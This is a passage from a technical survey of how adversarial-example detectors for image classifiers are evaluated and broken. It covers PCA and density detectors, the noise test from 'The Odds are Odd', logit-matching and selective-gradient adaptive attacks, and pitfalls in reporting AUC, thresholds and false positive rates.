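This attack works only if small adversarial changes exist within the first k components. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues had reason to think that changes confined to those components would have to be larger. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), they proposed training the classifier on only the first k coefficients, so that changes along the other components have no effect. Their defence doesn't reject any inputs, but Carlini and Wagner included it among their ten detection schemes, and it directly tests whether adversarial examples depend on the later components.

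Bhagoji and colleagues derived the idea from linear classifiers, which multiply each coefficient by a weight and add up the results. If images vary along component i with variance λᵢ, components have equal influence on the result when their weights are proportional to 1/√λᵢ, so a useful component with little variance needs a large weight. The shortest attack on a linear classifier changes each coefficient in proportion to its weight, and therefore changes the low-variance components most. Removing these components discards a little information but greatly reduces how much an attacker can alter the result with a small change to the image.

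The defence worked as predicted for a linear classifier on MNIST. Keeping 80 components reduced the success rate of the best possible attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 from 99.04% to 19.75%, even though the attacker knew about the defence. The gain was smaller for a neural network with two fully connected hidden layers. The C&W attack needed an L2 distance of 2.16 instead of 1.5 to fool it on 90% of the images. Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledged that a convolutional network, the standard type for images, gained only marginally.

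Carlini and Wagner trained 26 fully connected networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. The most robust network kept 25, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the one that kept all 784. But it was still less robust and less accurate than almost any convolutional network with no defence.

To check whether the type of network was hiding a real benefit, they also projected each image onto the first components, converted it back and trained a convolutional network on the resulting images. This network was no harder to fool than one trained on the original images. Small adversarial changes therefore exist within the first components, and the threefold gain was specific to fully connected networks.

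Li and Li's detector applies PCA to hidden activations and has one linear classifier per convolutional layer. It accepts an image only if every classifier does. On ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial images made with L-BFGS, an early attack, with no false positives. Carlini and Wagner retrained the detector on adversarial images made with the C&W attack. On MNIST, the first classifier caught 62% of these and wrongly rejected 37% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 56% and 40%. Because any one classifier can reject an image, false positives accumulated from layer to layer, and the full detector rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Both the attack and the dataset had changed, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributed to the difference.

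Even after these results, papers still relied on the idea that adversarial changes lie in the last components. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) reports a detection rate of 93.36% and describes the difference between clean and adversarial images as a property of the dataset, because it appeared across several attacks and networks. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) assumes that adversarial noise lies mainly in the least significant components. Its detector alters an image along those components and flags it if the label changes. Agreement among standard attacks is weak support for either design, since none of those attacks is built to avoid the last components.

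### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from a geometric assumption. Natural images occupy a small, structured region of the space of all possible images, and an adversarial change should push an image out of it. They measured this in the last hidden layer, where a trained network has already grouped similar images together. If r(x) is the list of activations in that layer and Xₜ is the set of training images with the predicted label t, the density score is

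K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖r(x) − r(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over all s in Xₜ

Each training image contributes up to 1 if its activations are close to those of x and almost nothing if they are far away. The width σ sets what counts as close.

In the detector paper's CIFAR-10 test, 92.4% of C&W adversarial images had a lower density than their originals. When Carlini and Wagner made the same comparison, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals. A detector that rejects low-density images cannot work if most adversarial images look more typical than the originals.

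The two groups used different versions of the C&W attack. Feinman and colleagues chose the L0 version, which changes as few pixels as possible but may change them a lot. Its mean L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 was 2.70, roughly sixteen times the 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner's L2 version needed against their own undefended network. The networks also differed, so the attack may not explain the whole reversal, but low density was still not a general property of adversarial CIFAR-10 images.

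Feinman and colleagues had already recorded a similar reversal with their other score, uncertainty, which measures how much predictions vary under dropout. When they stopped an iterative version of FGSM as soon as the label changed, uncertainty rose for 83.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. When they continued the same attack for a fixed number of steps well past that point, it rose for only 4.0%. They responded by combining uncertainty with density, which fell for 98.8% of the images from the longer attack. This combination covers the attacks they tried, but an attacker can aim for an image that is typical on both scores.

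On MNIST, the density score did detect C&W images. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until its density was above the median for training images. This raised mean L2 distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, about the point at which people start to notice the changes. They suggested that the detector works on MNIST because it is essentially a nearest-neighbour classifier, and such classifiers do fairly well on simple images. An evaluation on MNIST alone would have missed the failure on CIFAR-10.

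Grosse and colleagues had proposed a broader test, which compares a batch of images with a clean batch to check whether both come from the same distribution. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with images made with the C&W attack and found no significant difference in batches of 100, or even in a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

### The noise test in "The Odds are Odd"

The detector in *The Odds are Odd* depended on a trait of attacks rather than of a dataset. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann conjectured that common attacks fit their changes so closely to one image that random noise partly undoes them.

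Let y be the predicted class and i any other class. The test measures the average effect of noise δ on the gap between their logits:

D(x) = E[ (Z(x+δ)ᵢ − Z(x+δ)ᵧ) − (Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ᵧ) ]

E is the average over many random draws of the noise, so D(x) is the average amount by which noise reduces the predicted class's lead over class i. Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the detector standardises D(x) using clean images. It rejects the input if the standardised value exceeds a threshold for any class i.

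Tramèr and colleagues split D(x) into two parts to see why standard attacks fail:

- the noise term, s₁ = E[ Z(x+δ)ᵢ − Z(x+δ)ᵧ ], which is large and positive if noise often makes the classifier prefer class i;
- the confidence term, s₂ = Z(x)ᵧ − Z(x)ᵢ, which is large if the classifier strongly prefers its predicted class before any noise is added.

An image passes only if the sum s₁ + s₂ is small. The following invented values show which images pass with a threshold of 1.

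| Image | Confidence term s₂ | Noise term s₁ | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | −5.8 | 0.2 | Accept |
| PGD | 35 | −20 | 15 | Reject |
| C&W, low confidence | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 | Reject |
| Logits copied from a clean image | 6 | −5.5 | 0.5 | Accept |

PGD keeps increasing the wrong label's lead until its last step, so it produces an abnormally large s₂. Noise removes part of that lead, and the detector can recognize the image by this drop. A low-confidence C&W image lies just past the boundary between two classes, so s₂ is close to zero, but a little noise pushes the image back across the boundary and makes s₁ large. The detector catches the two attacks for opposite reasons, and neither reason applies to an adversarial image with ordinary confidence and resistance to noise.

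Roth and colleagues had evaluated the test more thoroughly than most. With a wide ResNet, a common convolutional network, the test detected 99.1% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 and rejected 0.2% of clean ones. Detection stayed nearly constant whether PGD took 10 steps or 1,000, because the extra steps still maximised confidence.

They also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. Detection fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives. They wrote that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector". Averaging over the noise lowers s₁, but the loss still rewards high confidence, so s₂ stays abnormally large.

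The same experiments included a comparison that favoured the test, because PGD targeted the whole of an adversarially trained system but only the classifier in Roth and colleagues' method. The adversarially trained system, a wide ResNet that had learned from adversarial examples with their correct labels, classified 55.2% of PGD images correctly. Roth and colleagues reported 92.7% for their method, which also tries to recover the true label. When their attacker took the noise into account, that figure dropped to 56.0%, less than one percentage point above the ResNet's.

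### Copying the logits of a clean image

Tramèr and colleagues kept PGD but gave it a different goal. For an image x, they picked a clean image xₜ from another class t and searched within the budget for an x′ that minimises

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖₂²

An ordinary attack succeeds with any logits in which the target class t ranks first. Logit matching instead optimizes the input to match the logits of a real image, so the wrong label leads by a normal margin. The loss increases if that lead is too large or too small.

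Tramèr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the designers' released code and an L∞ budget of 8/255. The attack always fooled the classifier. With a single source of noise, the detector caught 17% of the adversarial images. A version with ten sources needed thousands of noisy copies per image but caught only 10%. Each added source gives clean images another chance to fail, so the defender had to loosen the thresholds to keep the false positive rate fixed.

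They then averaged the matching loss over noise as well, and detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate.

| Attack on the wide ResNet | Images detected |
|---|---|
| PGD against the classifier alone | 99.1% |
| PGD loss averaged over noise | 71.4% |
| Logit matching, one noise source | 17% |
| Logit matching, ten noise sources | 10% |
| Logit matching averaged over noise | 0% |

Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise. The decisive change was in what the attack averaged.

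### Retraining the detector

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini and colleagues independently developed a very similar attack. They computed the average logits of clean images in each class, with and without noise, and moved the adversarial image towards both averages for its target class instead of copying one image. On a smaller ResNet, at a moderate noise level and a 1% false positive rate, the noise test caught 96.6% of images from an attack with the C&W loss but 0.3% of the mimicry images. Across all noise levels, it caught at most 2.2% of the mimicry images, even at a 5% false positive rate.

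They then trained a small neural network to detect adversarial examples from the logits with and without noise, to test whether using the same information better would help. It beat the original test on images made with the C&W loss, detecting 99.9% of them at a 1% false positive rate, but it detected at most 1.6% of the mimicry images at a 5% false positive rate.

A version trained on mimicry images caught 62.7% of new ones at the same 5% false positive rate. When Hosseini and colleagues added this detector's output to the attack's loss, its detection rate fell to 1.7%. They then ran 25 rounds of attacking the current detector and training it further on 1,000 of the resulting images and 1,000 clean ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry images. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 2.9% of images from a new attack aimed at it, so it rejected attacked images less often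 than clean ones.

Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. The retraining experiment alone does not prove this, because it covers only one small type of detector on one classifier and dataset. A more general argument is based on the detector's input.

### Why matching works against any statistic of the same features

Let r(x) now stand for the activations at any chosen layer, and suppose the detector computes its score from these alone, so that g(x) = h(r(x)) for some function h. The remaining layers of the classifier compute the label from the same activations. Suppose an attacker finds an x′ close to x with r(x′) = r(xₜ), where xₜ is a clean image that the classifier labels t. Then x′ also gets the label t and the same score as xₜ, so the detector cannot reject x′ without also rejecting xₜ, regardless of h's complexity or training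 data. A detector with a 1% false positive rate accepts 99% of clean images, so it is easy to find an xₜ that the detector accepts.

In practice the match is approximate. If h changes by at most L for each unit of change in the activations, the two scores differ by at most L · ‖r(x′) − r(xₜ)‖. The attacker needs this difference to be smaller than the distance between the score of xₜ and the threshold.

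The argument applies to the kernel density score, which uses only the last hidden layer, and to a generative classifier's detector that rejects unusual class probabilities. It does not fully apply to the noise test, because two images with the same logits can respond differently to noise, which is why 17% of the images were still detected after plain logit matching. Matching one layer also matches all later layers but not earlier ones, so if a detector uses several layers, the attacker must match the earliest of them or several at once.

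The matching technique is older than most of these detectors. Sabour and colleagues introduced it as "feature adversaries", and *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) generalised it to any layer and any target activations.

Whether a close enough match exists within the budget has to be tested. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes a defence that compares an input's activations with those of training images, and tests it with an attack that matches features at the first layer. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with a budget of 0.3, and on 70.0% of images of street-view house numbers with a budget of 0.1. The paper attributes the successes to changes in the image's meaning, which would make them less damaging to the defence. These rates come from a single attack with a simple rule for choosing the image to match, so a stronger search might find more matches.

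### Adversarially trained classifiers

Matching is easy on an ordinary classifier because a tiny change to the pixels can move the activations a long way. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) expresses the aim as a condition on the activations:

‖x − x′‖₂ < ε implies ‖r(x) − r(x′)‖ < C · ε

for some constant C. If this holds and the activations of every clean image in other classes are more than C · ε away, no exact match exists within the budget.

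In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom and colleagues changed an ordinary image to increase one chosen activation of a robust network, and a recognisable feature gradually appeared in the picture. Substantially changing such a network's activations therefore tends to change the image visibly. Tramèr and colleagues cite this work as evidence that logit matching will probably fail on adversarially trained classifiers.

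They left open how well the noise test would work with such a classifier, and whether a better attack exists for the combination. This matters in practice because the adversarially trained wide ResNet in Roth and colleagues' comparison still mislabelled 44.8% of PGD images, and a good detector could reject some of these. But an attacker can succeed with any wrongly labelled image that scores below the threshold, even if it doesn't match a clean image. Tramèr and colleagues suggest putting the confidence term s₂ directly into the attack's loss.

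## Detection rates reported without a fixed false positive rate

A detection rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold φ raises both rates, so a researcher can reach almost any detection rate by accepting enough false positives. At the extreme, a detector that rejects every input catches every adversarial example. Many papers report the detection rate alone, or combine both kinds of error into a single accuracy figure or AUC.

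### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a service checks one million images, 100 of them adversarial, with a detector that has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. The detector rejects 95 of the adversarial images and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only about one in 527 rejected images is adversarial.

Accuracy does not show this. The detector classifies 95% of the million images correctly, while a detector that accepts every image stops no attacks but classifies 99.99% correctly.

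A false positive rate of 1% would still produce 9,999 false alarms. Reducing them to the number of true alarms would require a rate of about 0.0095%, or one clean image in roughly 10,500. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a detector with that rate would reject about one of them. The standard test sets are too small to confirm such a low rate.

Whether 49,995 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each one does. In this example, the service rejects about 526 clean images for every attack it stops. That may be acceptable if a rejected image only needs a quick look from an employee and a successful attack would do serious damage. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, describes the opposite case. If attacks are very unlikely and mistakes on them do little harm, any loss of accuracy on clean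 images may be unacceptable. The guidelines add that some applications can refuse noisy images, while others must still classify them correctly. A false positive rate measured on benchmark images with little noise may therefore be too optimistic for a system that receives noisy ones.

### What an AUC leaves out

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the AUC because, unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. This was sensible, since the right threshold depends on how a user weighs missed attacks against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% corresponds to guessing and 100% to perfect separation.

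In use, however, a detector runs at a particular threshold, and two detectors with the same AUC can behave very differently there. Consider two ROC curves:

- Curve A starts at a true positive rate of 0.8 with no false positives and rises in a straight line to 1. Its area is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9.
- Curve B rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 20%, then stays at 1. Its area is 0.2/2 + 0.8 = 0.9.

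| False positive rate | Detection rate, curve A | Detection rate, curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 10% | 82% | 50% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

Curve B is better only above a false positive rate of about 17%, where few systems could operate. The AUC gives that range far more weight than the useful range below 1%, which is only 0.01 wide and so can add at most 0.01 to the area.

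Results in *Learning to Verify*, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, show the same effect. They attacked their detector with a C&W-style L2 attack that also tried to evade it. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 1.4% of the adversarial images at a 1% false positive rate and 2.7% at 5%, although its AUC of 64.5% suggests a weak but working detector. Rejecting 5% of all images at random would have caught more than the detector did at the 5% rate. On images of house numbers the AUC was higher, at 71.5%, but the detection rates were similar, at 1.6% and 2.4%. The paper reports all three figures for each dataset, so readers can see the problem.

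The 2021 paper on SID, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, reported only AUC values, as Bryniarski and colleagues found when they re-tested the detector. SID compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second network that first applies a wavelet transform to the image. Its lowest AUC for any single attack was 0.95, which is compatible with any detection rate from 0% to about 96% at a 1% false positive rate. For example, a detector has an AUC of 0.95 if it catches nothing at false positive rates below 5% and everything from 5% up.

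Bryniarski and colleagues had to run PGD on the released code to get a usable baseline. At a 5% false positive rate, PGD succeeded at most 9% of the time, compared with 91% for an attack they designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. They had a similar difficulty with Dense Layer Analysis, a detector trained on the classifier's hidden activations. Its paper gave no result at a 5% false positive rate, and the closest result they could use was at 20%.

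Tramèr compared the claims of published detectors with the best results for robust classifiers. He could not derive a useful bound on the robust risk from a single AUC, so he concentrated on papers that reported a robust error directly or gave pairs of false positive and false negative rates. A paper that reports only an AUC is therefore harder to check for implausible claims.

### The false positives of the 2017 detectors

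When Carlini and Wagner tested detectors on C&W images that were not designed to evade them, several detectors caught most of the attacks only by rejecting a large share of clean images. The last column below shows the accuracy each result implies for a test set that is half clean and half adversarial.

| Detector | Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
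| Metzen | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 28% | 76.5% |
| Grosse and Gong | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40% | 65% |
| Li, first classifier | MNIST | 62% | 37% | 62.5% |
| Li, first classifier | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% | 58% |

The best version of Metzen's detector that Carlini and Wagner obtained caught 81% of attacks while wrongly flagging 28% of ordinary images. They found it difficult to train and very sensitive to the training settings, and better training might have improved it somewhat. They considered the 40% false positive rate of the Grosse and Gong detectors on CIFAR-10 enough by itself to count as a failure.

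Li's detector shows how quickly false positives add up when any one of several classifiers can reject an image. If k classifiers each reject a share p of clean images, independently of one another, together they reject

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A chain of five independent classifiers rejects 4.9% of clean images if each has a false positive rate of 1%, and 90% if each has a rate of 37%. Real classifiers in such a chain are neither independent nor equally accurate, but the full detector's false positive rates were just as bad, at 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. The design makes sense when each classifier has almost no false positives, as the first one did in Li and Li's own ImageNet test.

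Feinman's dropout detector did much better on weak attacks. On MNIST, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images at a false positive rate below 1%. Readers can interpret this detection rate directly because the false positive rate is reported with it.

Carlini and Wagner did not always give a false positive rate for their own results. They gave none when they reported that the Grosse and Gong detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST, or that the dropout detector caught 95% of C&W images on CIFAR-10. These figures may overstate how well the detectors work. That does not weaken the main finding, since an attacker with full knowledge of the detectors evaded them anyway.

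### Choosing the threshold

A defender has to set the threshold before knowing which attack will come. One sound method is to use only clean images, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did in *Learning to Verify*. They set the thresholds on 15% of the training images, which neither network had been trained on. They then measured the false positive rate again on test images, which is necessary because the rate can shift on new data.

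A researcher who looks at the ROC curve for the test attack and picks the best point on it is using information that a defender would not have. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) is a documented case. It reports the robust risk of its detector as

min over t of ( FPRₜ + FNRₜ + E )

where t is the threshold, FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of adversarial images that the detector accepts, and E is the classifier's error rate on clean images. The sum comes from Tramèr, who computed it at a fixed threshold. Taking the minimum over all thresholds gives the risk for a defender who already knew how this attack's images would score.

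With a single attack and many test images, the advantage may be small. It can become large if each attack gets its own best threshold, as these invented values show:

| Threshold | False positives | Attack 1 missed | Attack 2 missed | Sum, attack 1 | Sum, attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15% | 1% | 10% | 16% | 25% |
| Lenient | 2% | 3% | 60% | 5% | 62% |

Choosing the best row for each attack gives 5% and 25%, but no single threshold achieves both. The defender must accept either 16% and 25% or 5% and 62%.

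A threshold fixed in advance can also be poor. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a cut-off of 0.5 on the detector's probability. Averaged over all their experiments, the AUC was 0.877, but the accuracy at that cut-off was only 70.8%. If half of the test images were adversarial, the detection rate exceeded the false positive rate by 41.6 percentage points. A detector could reach this accuracy by catching 42% of attacks with almost no false positives, or by catching all of them while rejecting 58% of clean images.

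### Balanced test sets

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, although real attacks are probably much rarer. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) used half clean images and half adversarial images generated with FGSM, PGD and C&W. It reports 98% detection accuracy for C&W on Tiny-ImageNet and 100% in every other case. *RAID* (2020) also defines accuracy over a mixed set of normal and adversarial images.

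Both papers also use false positive rates, so their mixed test sets left out no essential information. An even split does not distort the detection rate, the false positive rate or the AUC, because none of them depends on the ratio of clean to adversarial images.

Carlini and Wagner warned that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful or entirely useless. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false positives has 60% accuracy, and so does one that catches every attack but rejects 80% of clean images. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of adversarial images in the test set.

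Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends even more on the split. The detector in the one-million-image example would have 95% precision on a balanced set, but it has about 0.19% in that example. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that the AUC is not ideal when one kind of image is much more common than the other. They mentioned the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, as an alternative that some consider more informative. This measure helps only if the test set has a realistic share of attacks or the researcher corrects for the difference.

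### Failed attacks counted as detections

An attack program returns an altered image even when it fails to change the classifier's label. Suppose a researcher attacks 1,000 images and 500 of the altered images fool the classifier. If the detector rejects 250 of those 500, its detection rate is 50%. Counting the 500 failed attacks as detected would raise the rate to 75%, although the detector did nothing to stop them.

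The same 75% would be a legitimate figure for the whole system, which gave a wrong answer for only 250 of the 1,000 attacked images. The error is presenting it as the detector's performance.

There is less evidence for this error than for the others. Neither Carlini and Wagner nor Bryniarski and colleagues attributed a published detection rate to this error. The checklist in the 2019 guidelines has no item on it, on balanced test sets, or on choosing thresholds with knowledge of the test attack. Readers should still check for the error, although there is no confirmed case among these detectors.

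Some recent experiments may have included failed attacks in their detection rates. In *GraphRectify*, the classifier still labelled about 9% of the attacked images correctly, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not say whether they removed these before scoring the detector. In *A Few Large Shifts*, the undefended classifier correctly labelled 25.75% of FGSM images and 47.17% of C&W images. With so many failures, the detection rate over all attacked images could be considerably higher or lower than the rate over successful attacks, depending on whether failed attacks are easier or harder to detect.

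*Learning to Verify* avoids the ambiguity. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and kept 1,000 results that reached the chosen wrong label, 100 for each of the ten classes. They also reported the attacks' success rate in reaching that label, which was at least 96.4%. A detector can make it harder to fool the classifier and evade detection at the same time, and discarding failed attacks would hide this effect if the success rate were not reported.

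### Three better measures

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner recommended reporting at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve. The 2019 guidelines list a ROC curve among the most important items for any defence that rejects inputs. A false positive rate of 1% is barely visible on an axis that runs from 0 to 100%, so *ML-LOO* (2019) includes separate plots that cover only 0 to 20%.

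Bryniarski and colleagues measured SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that beat both the classifier and the detector when the false positive rate is N percent. They reported SR@5, because many earlier papers had used a 5% false positive rate, and SR@50 as an extreme case. A detector that rejects half of all clean images is useless in practice, so if an attack has a high SR@50, the defender has no workable threshold.

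Tramèr recommended robust accuracy with rejection, which also counts wrong labels and rejections on clean images against the defender.

The three measures can give quite different numbers for the same experiment. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 clean images, and its detector rejects 50 clean images, which is a false positive rate of 5%. A targeted attack gives 900 of the images the chosen wrong label and leaves the other 100 correctly labelled. The detector rejects 720 of the 900, so 180 attacks succeed.

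- The true positive rate is 720/900 = 80%.
- SR@5 is 180/1,000 = 18%.
- Robust accuracy under this attack is between 72% and 82%. The lower figure applies if the 50 mislabelled images, the 50 rejected ones and the 180 successful attacks all involve different images. The higher one applies if the first two groups lie entirely within the third.

Now suppose a weaker attack fools the classifier on only 450 images, and the detector again rejects 80% of them. The true positive rate stays at 80%, but SR@5 falls to 9%. The true positive rate measures only the detector, while SR@5 also reflects how well the attack works on the classifier. Robust accuracy also includes the classifier's ordinary mistakes on clean images, which the other two leave out. All three depend on the strength of the attack, so fixing the false positive rate does not correct for a weak attack.

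When a paper gives only separate error rates, Tramèr's sum provides a lower bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + E)

Tramèr applied his bound to a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the detector missed at most 19% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 20%, and the classifier's error on clean images was 5%. The bound is therefore 1 − (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.05) = 56%. A reader who saw only the detection rate would think the detector was 81% effective. He called the bound pessimistic because it may count the same image more than once, but the true figure cannot exceed 80% because the detector rejects a fifth of the clean images.

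### What papers of 2025 and 2026 report

Recent papers differ in the metrics they report. NCCR and AEGIS report AUC values, and FeatureLens reports accuracy. *A Few Large Shifts* also relies on AUC, but an appendix adds detection rates, clean accuracy and robust accuracy at several false positive rates. At a 5% false positive rate, its detector lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.49% to 88.70%.

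The appendix gives a robust accuracy of 99.27% under PGD at the same setting, but this covers only the attacked images. Tramèr's robust accuracy also requires the clean version of each image to pass, so it can't exceed clean accuracy, whereas the 99.27% does. Combining the 99.27% with the clean accuracy puts Tramèr's measure between 87.97% and 88.70% for this attack. Two papers can therefore use "robust accuracy" to mean different things.

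Vashagh and Razavi-Far scored their detectors differently in two papers published about a month apart. *GraphRectify* (October 2026) mainly reports AUC, along with accuracy at a 0.5 threshold, and does not fix a false positive rate. *Learning to Verify* (November) reports AUC, true positive rates at fixed false positive rates, and the share of successful attacks that the detector accepts. On CIFAR-10 PGD images made to evade it, the detector has an AUC of 79.1%. It detects 21.5% of these images at a 1% false positive rate and 38.8% at 5%, and accepts 57.2% of the successful attacks.

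## Adaptive attacks with the wrong loss or untuned settings

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the proposed defence, rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from recent editions of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Some were detectors, and others changed the classifier itself. Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen and found much lower accuracy than the papers had claimed, even though almost all of the papers had included an adaptive attack. Twelve of the thirteen research teams replied and confirmed the results.

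The thirteen defences are not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues picked them to illustrate different ideas. However, they chose them before knowing the results and reported on every one, so they did not get thirteen failures by leaving out successes.

The new attacks used only techniques that were already in the literature. In many of the original papers, the designers had tested their defence with an unchanged attack that had broken an earlier defence. This is a weak test because a new defence can stop an old attack and still be easy to break in another way. Tramèr and colleagues stated an informal theorem that, for any attack, it is possible to build a non-robust defence that stops it.

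### Consistent losses

An attack program searches for the image with the best loss value, and the researcher hopes that this image will also fool the system. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even an optimiser that always finds the best value within the budget may return an image that the classifier labels correctly or the detector rejects.

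*The Odds are Odd* used a noise-averaged loss in its PGD attack. This loss still rewarded extreme confidence, so improving it beyond a certain point made the image easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues list inconsistent losses as a theme in five of their thirteen case studies.

A loss can also be consistent but hard to optimise, for instance because its gradients are tiny or erratic. More steps and more random starting points may help with such a loss, but they do not repair an inconsistent one, since they only bring the attack closer to the wrong goal. A researcher who sees no change after increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 may therefore correctly conclude that the attack has converged, but also infer without justification that the detector is robust.

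### Why a single weight can fail

The usual adaptive attack on a detector minimises the joint loss L(f, x′, t) + λ · g(x′). An invented example with a single input value shows how every choice of the weight λ can fail. Let δ be the change to that value, and suppose that:

- the classifier gives the wrong label when δ is at least 0.3;
- the detector rejects the input when δ is greater than 0.6;
- the budget allows any δ from −1 to 1.

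Every δ from 0.3 to 0.6 is a successful attack. Now let the classifier's loss be −δ, which falls as the input moves towards the wrong label, and let the detector's score be δ. The joint loss is

−δ + λδ = (λ − 1)δ

This is a straight line, so its minimum lies at one end of the allowed range unless the line is flat.

| Weight | δ after the attack | Label | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | 1 | Wrong | Rejects |
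| λ exactly 1 | Stays at its starting value of 0 | Correct | Accepts |
| λ above 1 | −1 | Correct | Accepts |

No value of the weight λ makes the attack succeed, even though 15% of the allowed range contains successful attacks. A researcher who tried a hundred weights would find that the attack could fool the classifier or evade the detector, but never both. The loss is entirely responsible for this result, which could be mistaken for good evidence that the detector works.

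Bryniarski and colleagues call this problem perturbation waste. An attack wastes its budget when it far exceeds what one condition requires while the other remains unmet. At δ = −1, the score is 1.6 below the rejection threshold, which is further than the attack needs, but the label is still correct.

The waste arises because each term keeps rewarding progress after its condition has been met. One repair is to cut each term off at that point:

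max(0.3 − δ, 0) + λ · max(δ − 0.6, 0)

This loss is zero for every δ from 0.3 to 0.6 and positive everywhere else, so it is consistent for any positive λ. Carlini and Wagner had used the same kind of cut-off for the detector terms in their attack on MagNet. The weights can still cause difficulty on a real network, because an attack can get stuck at an image that meets neither condition, where any small step that improves one term makes the other worse by more.

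Another partial remedy is to check every intermediate image for success. With λ below 1 and small steps, the attack in the example passes through the successful range on its way from 0 to 1, so checking each image would find a success. This takes little computation, but in an image with thousands of pixel values, the attack's path may never cross the successful region.

When PGD attacks an undefended classifier, the only constraint is the perturbation budget. The budget has a simple shape, so the attack can clip the image back into it after each step and use the classifier's loss as its sole objective. A detector adds a constraint with a complicated shape, and there is no simple formula for moving an image back to the nearest point that the detector accepts. Researchers therefore add the detector's score to the loss and must choose how much weight to give it.

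On a neural network, a fixed λ can also fail because gradients change in size during the search, as with a fixed c in the C&W attack. Suppose the classifier's gradient is a thousand times smaller than the detector's at the original image but equally large near the wrong label. With λ = 1, the detector's term would determine almost every early step, and the attack might never get near the wrong label. With λ = 0.001, the two terms would be balanced at first, but the detector's term would have almost no effect later on. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that in the worst case no fixed λ works throughout, and the attacker has to retune it while attacking a single image.

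### Selective and orthogonal gradients

Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight altogether. Their selective attack looks at the current label before each step and follows only one gradient:

- if f(x′) ≠ t, use ∇L(f, x′, t), which moves the image towards the target label;
- if f(x′) = t, use ∇g(x′), which lowers the detector's score.

As in PGD, the attack moves against the chosen gradient and then clips the image back into the budget.

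In the one-dimensional example, with a step size of 0.1, the attack starts at δ = 0, where the label is correct, and follows the classifier's gradient to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.3 the attack succeeds, because the label is wrong and the detector accepts the input. If the attack continues, it follows the detector's gradient back to 0.2, where the label is correct again, then returns to 0.3, and keeps alternating between the two. Only the input at 0.3 is a success, so the program should save it instead of returning the last input.

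The starting point does not matter here. From δ = 1, where the label is wrong, the attack lowers the detector's score until it reaches 0.6, which the detector accepts. Any step size up to 0.3 works from either side, because a step that short cannot jump over the successful range.

The back-and-forth movement is harmless in this example, but it can make an attack on a real network very slow. The gradients of the classifier and the detector often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step on one undoes part of the last step on the other. The orthogonal version of the attack removes the conflicting part before it takes a step:

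- if f(x′) ≠ t, use ∇L − ((∇L · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g;
- if f(x′) = t, use ∇g − ((∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇L‖²) ∇L.

The dot products measure how much the two gradients overlap. Each resulting direction is perpendicular to the gradient of the function the attack is not currently optimizing, so a small step hardly changes that function.

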